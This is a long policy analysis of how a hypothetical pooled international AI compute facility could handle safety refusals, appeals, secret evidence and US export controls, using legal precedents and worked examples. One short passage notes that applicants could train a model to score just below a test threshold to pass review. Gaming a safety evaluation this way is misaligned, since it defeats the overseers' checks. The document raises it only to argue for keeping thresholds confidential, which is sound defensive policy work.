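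Defenders answer that the rules would also bind the leading firms. Amodei says Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. A copy of the post archived by The Code cites two Californian bills, SB 53 and SB 1047, that exempt companies below certain limits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages on the newer proposal in which Amodei says that complying with the law should not shield AI companies from lawsuits and that American states should be free to set stricter rules. VandeHei and Allen add that Anthropic recently delayed the pre-training of its next model by six weeks.

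Kahn mostly sides with the defenders, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. But restaurant inspectors do not work for competing restaurants, while some inspectors at the pooled facility would answer to governments whose companies compete with the applicant.

Some supporters of regulation also distrust the leading firms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also favours regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

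The defenders' best argument is also weaker at a pooled facility than in American politics. An American safety bill that Sacks attributes to Anthropic treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks fears that the bill will eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Application B is at about one-nineteenth of that threshold. But the draft treaty requires approval from 10^22 FLOP, a thousand times lower, so it would not exempt small firms from inspection.

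Safety and rivalry between states are also hard to separate in the proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to work with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Someone can sincerely hold both views, but a Chinese start-up turned down by an American inspector would still have reason to wonder whether the refusal was based on safety or rivalry.

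### Europe's open preference for its own firms

The European Union openly reserves the right to exclude foreign companies from running its AI gigafactories. Under the amended EuroHPC regulation, organisations from non-participating states can be restricted or excluded if their participation would go against the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, asks officials to use this power rigorously. The letter calls for barring any consortium in which a large non-European cloud company has a dominant or controlling position, and for reserving computing capacity for European users, with priority for start-ups, smaller firms and research institutions.

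The letter argues that Europe is paying for gigafactories so that its companies do not have to rely entirely on foreign suppliers, and that American cloud companies controlling them would defeat that purpose. The fear of losing access is reasonable. Kahn cites a Financial Times report that the British government is studying what would happen if Britain lost access to the best American models, after the United States briefly restricted foreign access to one of Anthropic's models in June 2026. But the European AI Forum's members also compete with the companies they want to exclude, so they would gain from the policy even if the risk of dependence were small.

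An open preference is still better than a false safety finding. A company that loses a contract because it is foreign knows why and can look for a European partner or lobby to change the rule, whereas one that the facility wrongly labels dangerous may also lose customers and investors elsewhere. The members of a pooled facility could openly reserve a fifth of its machine time for firms from countries with little computing capacity. They should decide this when they divide up the time, and keep it out of the safety review.

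### Who should decide

| Who decides | Main advantage | How incumbents could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Can act quickly and controls the building | It could turn away its own firms' competitors |
| United States and China | Both would trust the result | Each could block any competitor |
| All members | No single state is in control | Governments could trade votes, and few delegates would understand the projects |
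| Independent experts | They understand the danger best | Many have worked for leading firms or hope to |
| Mixed panel | Experts judge the danger, and states can raise secret evidence | States could appoint loyal experts |

Giving more states a veto would not make the process fairer. Suppose each state wrongly objects to 5% of harmless projects, for whatever reason, and that the objections are independent. If two states have vetoes, about 10% of harmless projects fail. If all thirty members have one, 79% fail (1 − 0.95^30). Under majority voting, no state can block a project alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-member Board of Governors approves technical cooperation projects this way, without giving any state a veto. But governments may vote with their allies.

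A mixed panel looks best for application B. The facility's review board would judge the danger, and any member state could object in writing on one of the listed grounds. Three experts would then have 30 days to decide whether the objection had a plausible connection to the project. None of them should come from the objecting state, the applicant's state or a major competitor's home state. Similarly, WTO rules bar citizens of the governments in a dispute from sitting on the panel unless the parties agree.

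This would mean changing the draft agreement, because an inspector's refusal would no longer be final. If the United States and China rejected the change, the members could leave the vetoes in place but require written reasons and publish how often each country used its veto. Even so, a government could still block a competitor.

### Signs of abuse

The most obvious sign of protection is a higher refusal rate for applicants from some countries. Suppose the facility decides 60 applications for commercial models. It refuses 4 of 40 from the United States and China (10%) and 6 of 20 from everywhere else (30%). A board that treated everyone alike would still produce a gap at least that large in this direction about 6% of the time by chance. Some projects may also be more dangerous than others, so the facility should compare applications with similar computation, data and test results. It should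 count withdrawn applications too, because firms that expect a refusal may give up before the decision.

A long delay can do as much damage as a refusal. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a competitor that started six months later could match the start-up's model with 58% of the computation. The facility should therefore publish how long decisions take for each group of applicants. One slow decision may only mean that a reviewer was ill, but repeated delays for incumbents' competitors without written explanations would be suspicious.

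A reviewer's reasons can also reveal that they are protecting an incumbent. One warning sign, as in the salmon case, is a draft that recommends approval followed by a final report that recommends refusal without new evidence. Another is a condition that has little to do with the danger, such as a ban on selling the model in a country where an American firm is the market leader. It would also be suspicious if an incumbent released a product based on the start-up's training method soon after the review, although two companies can have the same idea.

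The best evidence that a refusal protects incumbents would be an approval for an incumbent whose project carried the same risk. Auditors could test for this by taking an application that the facility had approved for a leading firm, changing the name and country, and giving it to reviewers who had not seen the original. If the reviewers often refused the altered version, the auditors would have found bias without guessing at anyone's motives. They should also run the test in reverse, submitting a refused start-up's application under an incumbent's name.

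Suppose the Chinese inspector approves application B and the American inspector refuses it, saying the model could help with cyberattacks. Six months earlier, both had approved an American company's model of about the same size. The start-up could train a small version with 3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which takes 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 23 minutes on the whole facility. This is below the level at which the draft requires the inspectors' approval. The operator would then give it the same hacking tests as a small version of the American model.

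If the two models did about equally well at hacking, the American inspector would have to name another relevant difference, such as who will receive the weights. Without one, the board should approve application B on the same terms as the American model, or impose stricter terms on both. If the start-up's version did much better, the board could keep the full model's weights at the facility or refuse the run. That refusal would be justified even though an American company would gain from it.

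## Giving refused applicants a right of appeal

If the start-up behind application B thinks it was refused for reasons unrelated to safety, it may want to sue, but it may not find a court willing to hear the case. States usually give international organisations immunity from lawsuits so that no member can use its own courts to control them. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, American courts dismissed a claim by victims because the UN was immune.

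International organisations' immunity from lawsuits has exceptions, but a refused applicant could not rely on them. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that a 1945 law gives these organisations only the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over commercial activities. But a treaty can grant broader immunity. The Indian villagers who won that ruling against the World Bank's private-lending arm also later lost their case, because their complaint was mainly about events in India. The European Court of Human Rights held in 1999 that immunity depends partly on whether claimants have a reasonable alternative to the courts. In 2013 it upheld the UN's immunity against relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, although they had no alternative.

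Many organisations have tribunals for employment disputes. The one at the International Labour Organization, for example, hears complaints from the staff of CERN and dozens of other bodies. A refused applicant is not an employee, so the members of a pooled facility would have to write a right of appeal into the founding treaty and make rulings on those appeals binding on the operator.

### Four existing systems

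EuroHPC is an EU body, so applicants can challenge it in the EU's courts. They can also contest a refusal of computing time internally. PetaSC's *Access Policy of the Discoverer supercomputer* (2024) covers a EuroHPC machine in Bulgaria and borrows heavily from EuroHPC's own policy. It allows refused applicants to ask for information and appeal, under conditions set in each call for applications.

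Refused applicants may find it easier to reapply than to appeal. In its call for AI projects, EuroHPC JU (2024) advised applicants who failed the administrative check to correct their proposals and resubmit them by a later deadline. But the largest allocations have only two deadlines a year, according to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, so an applicant might wait months for the next one.

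The EU's General Court (2026) has ruled on a EuroHPC refusal, though the case concerned a grant rather than computing time. A consortium of 11 organisations applied for funding for medical computing, but its proposal scored 8 points out of 15 and needed 10. EuroHPC refused it in August 2022 and rejected a request for review in April 2023. Three members sued, and the court ruled against them in February 2026, three and a half years after the refusal.

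EuroHPC had argued that so few members could not sue without the rest. The judges disagreed, and a pooled facility should likewise let any partner in a project appeal. On the other points, the ruling shows how limited a right of appeal can be. The internal review covered only whether EuroHPC had followed its procedure, even though an online manual had told applicants that they could also raise factual errors. The court would overturn the experts' assessment only if the applicants showed that it was implausible. To prove their claim of unequal treatment, the applicants had to show that their proposal was comparable to the successful ones, but they had seen only partly disclosed evaluation reports on those proposals.

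When the US Commerce Department intends to refuse an export licence, it tells the exporter, gives its reasons as far as national security allows, and says what changes might make it reconsider. The exporter has 20 days to respond and can appeal a final refusal, but only to the senior official who runs the licensing agency.

The World Bank has a more independent system for companies accused of fraud or corruption in projects it finances. A company can contest the charges before a board of seven outsiders, who look at the evidence afresh and publish their decisions. The UN Ombudsperson, an independent reviewer, handles requests from people and organisations on the sanctions list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State.

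| System | Who may appeal | Who decides | Grounds | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC grants | Refused applicants | EuroHPC, then the EU courts | Procedure, then legality | 7 months for the review and almost 3 years in court, in the 2026 case | The court can annul the refusal |
| US export licences | Refused exporters | Head of the licensing agency | Any error | 45 days to file, no fixed deadline for a ruling | Final, with almost no access to the courts |
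| World Bank sanctions | Accused firms and people | Seven outsiders | Facts and penalty | 90 days to respond | Can impose or drop the penalty |
| UN Ombudsperson | Anyone on the list | Ombudsperson, then a committee of states | Whether the listing still has a credible basis | 6 to 10 months before the report | A recommendation that is hard to block |

A pooled facility could copy the American letter and the World Bank's outside board. It should not limit appeals to procedure, as EuroHPC does, because the start-up's main complaint would be that the reviewers had misjudged the danger.

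### How European courts dealt with a secret list

In October 2001, the UN committee in charge of the sanctions list added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to it. Two days later the European Union froze his assets by regulation. Nobody gave him the evidence or a hearing. A person who wanted to get off the list then had to persuade a government to raise the matter.

Kadi could not sue the United Nations, so he challenged the EU's regulation. He lost in 2005, when the EU's lower court held that it had almost no power to review a measure that carried out a Security Council decision. In September 2008 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed that ruling. It held that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they implement UN decisions, and that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to defend himself and to have a court review his case. It gave the EU three months to correct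 these violations.

The European Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons, received his comments and put him back on the EU list before the three months were up. He sued again and won in 2010. The Commission, the Council and Britain appealed and lost in the Court of Justice in July 2013. The court found most of the reasons specific enough for Kadi to answer, but nobody had produced evidence to support them. The judges required at least one reason with a solid factual basis. They also held that the court would decide without any evidence the authorities withheld from it.

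The UN committee had already removed Kadi from its own list in October 2012, after he petitioned the Ombudsperson. The Security Council had created that office in December 2009, under pressure from his case and similar ones.

Kadi succeeded because the EU had passed a regulation that its courts could annul, whereas the start-up would face only a refusal by the pooled facility's operator, which has legal immunity. When the court sent Kadi's case back, the Commission repeated its decision, so an appeal panel should be able to approve a project itself.

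### The Ombudsperson's record

At first the Ombudsperson could only report to the committee, which needed the agreement of all 15 members to remove a name. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep the name or a member refers the case to the Security Council.

By September 2024 the Ombudsperson process had produced 102 decisions, according to the United Nations (2024). The committee had granted 71 requests, or 70%, which removed 66 people and 28 organisations from the list. The success rate has fallen, based on a comparison with figures from the United Nations (2021) and an earlier United Nations report.

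| Period | Decisions | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to February 2018 | 74 | 57 | 17 |
| February 2018 to late 2021 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Late 2021 to September 2024 | 14 | 6 | 8 |

The decline may mean only that the weakest listings went first, and the later numbers are small. Even so, 71 removals suggest that many names had stayed on the list without a good current reason. Some of the listings may have been justified at first, because the Ombudsperson considers the situation at the time of the request and people can change. The office's independence also remains a concern, and the Chinese text of the United Nations (2024) report discusses how to strengthen it.

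### Secret evidence

The facility should withhold its reasons for a refusal only to protect an intelligence source, a detection method, another applicant's secrets or information that would help someone cause serious harm. The first exception might apply if a member state learns from a spy that the investor who owns 27% of the start-up once passed a model to a restricted company, and tells the board. The appeal panel should decide whether an exception applies.

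In a closed session, the panel could examine the file without the start-up and might find little more than a rumour. But if the accusation in the file is that the investor handed over the weights in Vienna in March, the panel cannot know that he spent that month in hospital. A summary giving the accusation and the approximate date would let him answer without revealing who reported it.

A cleared advocate can challenge parts of the file that the summary leaves out. Britain introduced such lawyers, called special advocates, in 1997. They argue against the secret evidence on a person's behalf, but after reading it they generally need permission to speak to that person again. In a 2009 judgment on terrorism suspects detained in Britain, the European Court of Human Rights held that suspects must learn enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively. The start-up should therefore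 always get a summary, even if it has an advocate.

Clearance is harder to arrange between rivals, since the United States would not show its intelligence to a lawyer China had cleared. The facility could keep a list of advocates from several countries and let the state that holds the evidence choose one. The panel could also read the file on that state's premises. An earlier United Nations report describes the UN Ombudsperson doing something similar, meeting officials in their own capital to gather information on a case.

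If the state still refuses to show the panel its evidence, the panel should ignore the accusation, as the Court of Justice did in Kadi's case. The panel could then ignore a true warning, which is a serious risk for a facility that hosts dangerous models. But if the panel accepted accusations it could not check, any member could block a competitor by mentioning a secret report.

### How much to explain

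Detailed reasons can help dishonest applicants. If a refusal letter gives the search terms that flagged the data or the score a model must stay below, the applicant can reword the files or train the model to score low enough on the test. Anyone planning a dangerous project could also submit a harmless imitation first to learn what the reviewers look for.

Honest applicants are worse off when the board doesn't explain a refusal, because they cannot correct a mistake or tell whether the board is protecting an incumbent. Without an explanation, the members also cannot see when the board has screened an application poorly. The EU kept Yassin Kadi's assets frozen for years, although it never produced evidence in court for its reasons.

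The two arguments mostly concern different information. The start-up needs to know that the board fears cyberattacks, which abilities worry it, and whether keeping the weights at the facility would help. Responding to these reasons usually means making the project safer. Search terms, exact thresholds and test questions mainly help people avoid detection, so the facility can keep those secret and let the appeal panel check them. There is some overlap, because an applicant who learns which ability worries the board also learns what to hide.

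### A procedure with deadlines

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Written reasons, including any change that would lead to approval | With the refusal |
| Applicant amends the project or appeals | 30 days after the refusal |
| Original board rules on an amended project | 21 days after receiving it |
| Fresh panel rules on an appeal | 45 days after receiving it |
| Facility publishes an anonymised ruling | 30 days after the ruling |

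European research programmes differ widely in how long they give refused applicants to appeal. Eureka's *Eurostars redress procedure guidelines* (2026) reduced the filing period to 12 days in January 2026, while EIT Food's *Appeal Procedure/Redress Mechanism* (2026) extended its own from 5 days to 15 a month later. SyMeCo's *Redress Process* allows 30 days. A pooled facility should also allow 30, because a start-up may want to test a small model before appealing. If the board refuses an amended project, the applicant could have another 14 days to appeal.

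The panel should consider new evidence. Eureka considers only what was in the original application, which would exclude those tests. The panel should also see the files of similar projects that the facility has approved. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, by contrast, does not let a refused applicant refer to the evaluation of other proposals (ECMWF, 2025). That rule protects competitors' secrets, but it would make favouritism almost impossible to prove. If only the panel reads the other files, it can compare the projects without revealing those secrets.

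The panel would consist of five experts who had no part in the refusal, and the review board's conflict-of-interest rules would apply to them. Finding five should be easy if the pool of reviewers is as large as EuroHPC JU's committee of 91.

An appeal corrects some wrongful refusals but also gives dangerous projects another chance at approval. In the earlier example, a nine-member board needs six votes to approve a project, and each member recognises 70% of dangerous projects and wrongly objects to 20% of harmless ones. Suppose the appeal panel's members have the same error rates, all refused applicants appeal, and everyone's errors are independent.

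| Rule for overturning a refusal | Dangerous projects approved in the end | Harmless projects refused in the end |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 2.5% | 8.6% |
| 4 of 5 votes | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| 5 of 5 votes | 2.8% | 5.8% |

In practice an appeal would change less than this, because the original board and the appeal panel would read much of the same material and make some of the same mistakes. Four votes seem reasonable for most projects, but the panel should be unanimous if a project could help someone cause mass deaths. Amended projects should go back to the original board, so that applicants cannot keep making small changes until a new group happens to approve.

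A refused job should not start while the appeal is pending. If the operator stops a running job, it should keep the latest snapshot and hold the weights, and the applicant should keep its unused machine time. The panel's chair could rule within three days on whether a harmless part of the work, such as a clinic's inference service, may continue. If the applicant wins, the job resumes from the snapshot.

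Published rulings would show later applicants how the panel interprets the rules and let outsiders look for bias. The UN never reveals the names of unsuccessful petitioners, and the facility could do the same. Removing the name may not hide an applicant's identity if it is the only start-up in the world training a certain kind of model, so the facility should also leave out the model's size and the applicant's country. It could report applicants' countries separately in yearly totals.

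### Application B on appeal

Suppose the board refuses application B because the model might help with cyberattacks and because of the secret report about the investor. The refusal letter gives both grounds and summarises the accusation that he gave a restricted company the weights of a language model in 2025.

The start-up appeals after ten days. It submits test results showing that the small version of its model was no better at hacking than the small version of an American model that the facility had approved. The investor replies that anyone could already download the weights when he passed them on. The start-up also offers to cancel his contractual right to a copy of the new model.

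The accusing state lets the panel and a cleared advocate read its file. The advocate points out that the file contains no information on whether the weights were secret, and the panel confirms that the developer had published them two months before the transfer. The panel approves the project by four votes to one, on the same terms as the American model and on condition that the investor gives up his right to a copy. If the file had shown that he transferred secret weights, the panel could have upheld the refusal, and the start-up could have applied again after he sold his stake.

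The ruling comes 55 days after the refusal. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, a competitor could by then train an equally good model with about 15% less computation, so the delay would do the start-up some harm even though it won its appeal.

### When a state appeals

A state can apply for machine time itself, as the health ministry does in application C. If the board refuses, the ministry should appeal to the same kind of panel as the start-up and need the same number of votes. The state's delegates should not vote on anything connected with the case. If a government withholds its own evidence for security reasons, the panel should decide without it.

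The right of appeal should belong to the applicant. If governments appealed on behalf of their companies, they would control which companies get a hearing. Before 2006, people on the UN sanctions list depended on governments in this way to seek their removal. Unlike a start-up, a government can also raise a refusal in the facility's governing council, or threaten to withhold money or leave the treaty.

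Some disputes are about what the treaty means rather than how dangerous a project is, such as whether the ban on weapons work covers an air force's weather forecasts. CERN's convention sends unresolved disputes between its members to the International Court of Justice unless they agree on another method. That court often takes years, and an international organisation cannot be a party to its cases. A pooled facility's treaty could instead send disputes to three arbitrators and require a ruling within six months. The state and the facility would each choose one arbitrator, and those two would choose the third. The disputed job would stay suspended until the ruling, but the state's other projects should continue unless the dispute affects them too.

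## When export controls override the facility's decision

A project can pass every check at a pooled facility and still be illegal under the law of the country that supplied the chips. Suppose the start-up behind application B is headquartered in Shenzhen. The review board approves the project, but the American licence for the facility's chips does not allow a Chinese company to use so many of them. Chinese companies could be barred from most of the shared machine, even though China would lead the draft treaty together with the United States.

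### How an American rule follows a chip abroad

The United States requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to certain countries, or to companies based in them. A licence can carry conditions, including some that cover people who log in from elsewhere. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a limit on fine-tuning, among many other conditions, for data-centre operators approved in advance. These operators also could not train the largest models for companies from outside a list of close allies, though customers could still run models. They had to report their chips twice a year, keep records for five years and accept audits. An operator that broke the conditions could lose its approval and be refused more chips.

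American export controls still apply after the chips arrive. Moving the chips to another country, or transferring them to someone else in the same country, can require a new licence. Since November 2026, a change in how they are used can also require one. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, if a data centre starts to supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, its owner or operator must get a licence. Morrison Foerster says this applies even if the owner had no part in the original sale.

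Buying chips made outside the United States does not avoid these rules. Under the foreign direct product rule, American law covers a foreign-made chip if either the chip or a major part of the factory that made it is the direct product of certain American technology or software. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI chips and rely on American design software and machinery, so the chips fall under American law even if they never enter the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) extended this coverage to advanced chips going anywhere in the world.

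*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces the exemption for remote access, which the November rule narrowed, to 2009, when BIS advised that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed this in 2014, but in May 2025 it warned that renting out computing power to train AI models for parties based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo could help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. According to an article by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq (2025), a provider may need a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that a model will serve such a purpose. The warning also covers Americans who help with the training, so an American engineer at a pooled facility in Geneva might need a licence to work on such a model.

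The guidance did not forbid all training for Chinese companies. But a general-purpose model can be used for military or commercial purposes, and the operator may not know how it will be used until after the training.

### The rules in late 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send advanced chips to almost any country and limited the number most countries could get. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. None had appeared by June 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

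In the meantime, Chinese companies may have bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A Reuters source in the chip supply chain put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands (Quartz, 2026). On 31 May 2026, BIS stated that such subsidiaries had needed a licence since November 2023, wherever they were (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A facility that had relied on the government's earlier announcement could have unknowingly broken the law.

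The rule of 19 November 2026 finally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and added the controls on remote access.

| Subject | January 2025 rule | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips need a licence | Almost everywhere | Countries in older risk groups, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| Foreign-made chips | Covered wherever they go | Unchanged |
| Weights of very large models | Controlled | No longer on the control list |
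| Remote use by companies from embargoed countries | Limits on training the largest models | Licence needed above about 760 H100s |

American companies are exempt from the licence requirement for the five added countries if the exporter files reports. A pooled facility in Singapore would therefore need a licence for chips that an American cloud company could install elsewhere in the country without one.

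Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) observes that the Trump administration has applied many of the AI Diffusion Rule's security and customer checks country by country or case by case. For example, the administration promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" in licences for some Middle Eastern states. In January 2026 it began to consider sales to China of the Nvidia H200 and less advanced chips. For these sales, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) requires the exporter to certify, among other things, that the buyer has adequate security and that an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips. The buyer must also screen its own remote customers.

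Licences are usually confidential, so applicants to a shared facility might not know which conditions apply to them. The members should insist on publishing any condition that restricts who may use the machine.

Congress has been slower than the Commerce Department. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the export-control law itself to remote use. In June the sponsors of the much weaker Cloud Security Act were still complaining that China could get around the controls by renting chips it could not buy, IANS reported. The November rule does much of what they wanted, but a later administration could reverse it more easily than a law.

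European rules would also apply if the facility had a site in the EU. In September 2026 the European Commission added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips to its list of dual-use goods, which need authorisation to leave the EU. The change was to take effect after a two-month scrutiny period, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). To move listed chips from Germany to a second site in Kenya, the facility would need permission under both European and American law.

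### Withdrawing a hosted model

Export controls can also remove a model from the facility. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Clinics using one of these models through the facility would have lost it for 19 days, though neither they nor the operator had done anything wrong.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the United States claimed jurisdiction over the weights of very large models that foreign data centres produced with American chips, including later fine-tuned versions. The November 2026 rule dropped this control, but the repeal gives the facility little protection. The Commerce Department was not enforcing the control in June, but it still made Anthropic withdraw its models.

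The operator should keep a tested open model ready for any service that people depend on, even if that model is less capable than the closed one. Application A already starts from a public model, so an order to its developer would not shut down the Ethiopian clinics' service.

### Who is liable for the Shenzhen start-up's job

Application B would use all 10,000 chips for 38 hours, which is about 13 times the American threshold. The operator would need a licence, and American officials would decide case by case whether to grant it. If the operator ran the job without one, several parties could face legal consequences.

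The operator would face the greatest legal risk because it would have changed how the chips were used without permission. The chip seller would also be liable if it had known about the plan when it shipped the chips. Another American rule, General Prohibition 10, forbids anyone from using, financing, storing or servicing a controlled item if they know a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The rule could apply to the start-up, the facility's bank and the company that repairs the servers.

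Under these rules, knowing a fact includes being aware that it is highly probable. Morgan Lewis describes a $140 million penalty in July 2025 for an exporter that had reason to know about its violations. The operator could not claim that it didn't know about the headquarters in Shenzhen, since its own ownership check would have found it. Skipping the check would not protect the operator, because BIS treats a customer's failure to disclose its headquarters or parent company as a warning sign.

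The host state would also face pressure. The Bureau of Industry and Security threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. The host could pass a law forbidding the operator to obey American restrictions, but the operator would then have to break either that law or American law.

The operator should apply for a licence and hold the start-up's machine time while the application is pending. Running the job without a licence would be a poor choice, because the other members could lose spare parts and future chips over one project. Appealing to the facility's own panel would not help, since the panel cannot change American law. The operator should also state in writing that the project passed the safety review and is waiting only for the chip licence, so that nobody mistakes the delay for a safety refusal.

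The operator could also make the job smaller. With 750 chips, the main run would take

5.4 × 10^23 ÷ (750 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 1.8 million seconds

or 21 days. That would keep the start-up below the threshold, provided that the licence has no stricter condition and the model has no military or weapons purpose. However, the threshold appears to cover all companies from embargoed countries together. If China were entitled to a tenth of the facility, its companies' 1,000 chips would already exceed it.

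The exemptions are awkward for a research facility. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social networks show people, do not count towards the threshold. A Chinese cancer institute would therefore need a licence to use thousands of chips for research, while a Chinese retailer could use as many to recommend products without one.

### Five possible remedies

The members could try to prevent such conflicts when they write the treaty.

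| Remedy | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licences agreed in advance for all members | Refusals of individual users | The supplier state can withdraw them |
| Treaty immunity | Lawsuits and seizure of the machines | Sellers and banks remain liable |
| Chips from several suppliers | One company or country stopping deliveries | Most advanced chips fall under American law |
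| Sites in several states | Interference by one host | The American rules apply at every site |
| A stock of chips owned by the organisation | Interrupted deliveries | The rules on use still apply |

**Licences agreed in advance** would address the Shenzhen start-up's problem most directly. The United States created a similar scheme for data centres with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), which lets exporters supply approved centres without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that the host country must also give assurances that the technology will be safe and secure.

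A facility that includes China could not meet the conditions BIS added in January 2025. An approved operator had to be free of Chinese control and show that it did not depend on advanced Chinese chips. Anyone who had worked for the Chinese government needed an escort to enter the data centre, which would rule out most Chinese inspectors. The treaty would need a new kind of licence that covers applicants from every member for any project the facility approves.

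Washington might refuse to license Chinese members' workloads, since it restricts AI chips partly to keep them from helping the Chinese army. But American inspectors would see the code and data for every training run above 10^22 FLOP at the facility, which they cannot do when a Chinese company trains on its own machines. The case for licensing inference is weaker, because inspectors would monitor it less closely under the draft treaty. A compromise would be to license training for all members first and limit large inference accounts by purpose.

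The licence should also require the United States to give notice before withdrawing it. Six months' notice would let almost any approved run finish. The United States would probably want an exception for emergencies, which it could abuse, so the facility should at least be able to ask arbitrators for a quick ruling.

Treaty immunity would keep national courts from fining the organisation or seizing its machines, but it would not oblige Nvidia to deliver chips or a bank to handle payments. An American company would still have to obey American law. Congress can also override a treaty within the United States by passing a later law, so the members should ask for an exemption in the export-control law as well as in the treaty.

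The SESAME laboratory in Jordan shows how sanctions can affect an international organisation they do not target. SESAME produces intense X-rays for research. Its members include Iran, Israel and Pakistan. Iran promised $5 million towards the building costs, but sanctions on its banks kept it from transferring the money. The laboratory still opened in 2017, with help from other members and the European Union.

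If a pooled facility divided machine time according to contributions, a member in Iran's position would lose its share for reasons it could not control. Any licence agreed in advance should therefore cover payments as well as chips. If a bank still blocks a payment, the member should keep a basic allowance of machine time while the facility looks for another way to collect the payment.

Buying from several suppliers would give the facility limited protection from American export controls, because American and European chip companies would face much the same American rules. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS presumed that advanced Chinese chips, including three models of Huawei's Ascend, probably fall under American jurisdiction because their makers relied on American technology. Using, buying or financing these chips anywhere in the world therefore risks a violation, according to Mondaq. The facility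 would need American permission to install them.

Having sites in several states would protect the members if one host cut off the power or closed its borders. It would not keep the facility under the American threshold, because BIS counts linked data centres as one. Sites that shared no work or data might each get their own allowance, but spreading a Chinese company's job across them would look like evasion. One site could be in China, use Chinese chips and serve companies that the American licence excludes. The treaty's inspectors would have to supervise it, and other members would need American permission to help pay for it.

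A stock of chips has a precedent in nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in eastern Kazakhstan, which it filled in 2019 with about 90 tonnes, roughly enough for one large reactor. Donors gave $150 million to set it up and run it. A member state whose supply breaks down can buy from the reserve if it cannot get fuel elsewhere and the agency's inspections have found no diversion of nuclear material. The agency's director general decides, so the state does not need to win a political vote. The agency also signed transit agreements with Russia and China because Kazakhstan is landlocked.

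The facility could likewise keep spare chips. If 3% of its 10,000 chips failed each year, 900 spares would last three years and cost about $28 million at 2025 prices. Chips age faster than uranium, but under a cap on training the facility would have less need for the newest ones. A more important difference is that the agency can release its uranium under rules its members have accepted, whereas American law would still govern what users did with the chips after the facility bought them. Spare chips would therefore keep the machine running during a trade dispute, but they would not make it legal to serve the Shenzhen start-up.

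The fuel bank's rules for releasing uranium may be more useful than its stock. The facility could reserve 5% of its machine time for members whose researchers lose access to computing elsewhere for political reasons. The head of the facility would grant this time if the member had no unresolved inspection problems and the project had passed the usual review. The licence would have to cover the reserve in advance. The idea would also need testing, since no country drew on the fuel bank in its first five years.

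### When the members themselves want to exclude a state

None of these remedies would help if the other members wanted to exclude a state's researchers. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's member states decided through its governing council to let the laboratory's cooperation agreement with Russia lapse, although no foreign export rule forced them to. The agreement ended on 30 November 2024, and about 500 scientists at Russian institutes lost access to the laboratory.

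Russia was not a full member of CERN, so CERN could end the relationship by not renewing an agreement. It would be harder for a pooled facility to remove a state that helped pay for the machine. The treaty should set the majority needed to suspend a member, and the grounds for doing so, before anyone has a particular country in mind. It could allow suspension for breaking the compute cap or starting a war, but not for trade disputes.

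CERN handled individual researchers more carefully. Russians who worked for institutes in other countries could stay, and everyone had more than two years' warning. A pooled facility could likewise let approved jobs finish. It should also let departing users collect any data and weights they would otherwise have been allowed to take.

The start-up in Shenzhen would need a similar promise from the United States. If Washington granted a licence covering all members and later withdrew it with six months' notice, application B could still finish its 38-hour run. Without such a licence, the start-up would be limited to 750 chips for three weeks, provided other Chinese users had not already used up the allowance.
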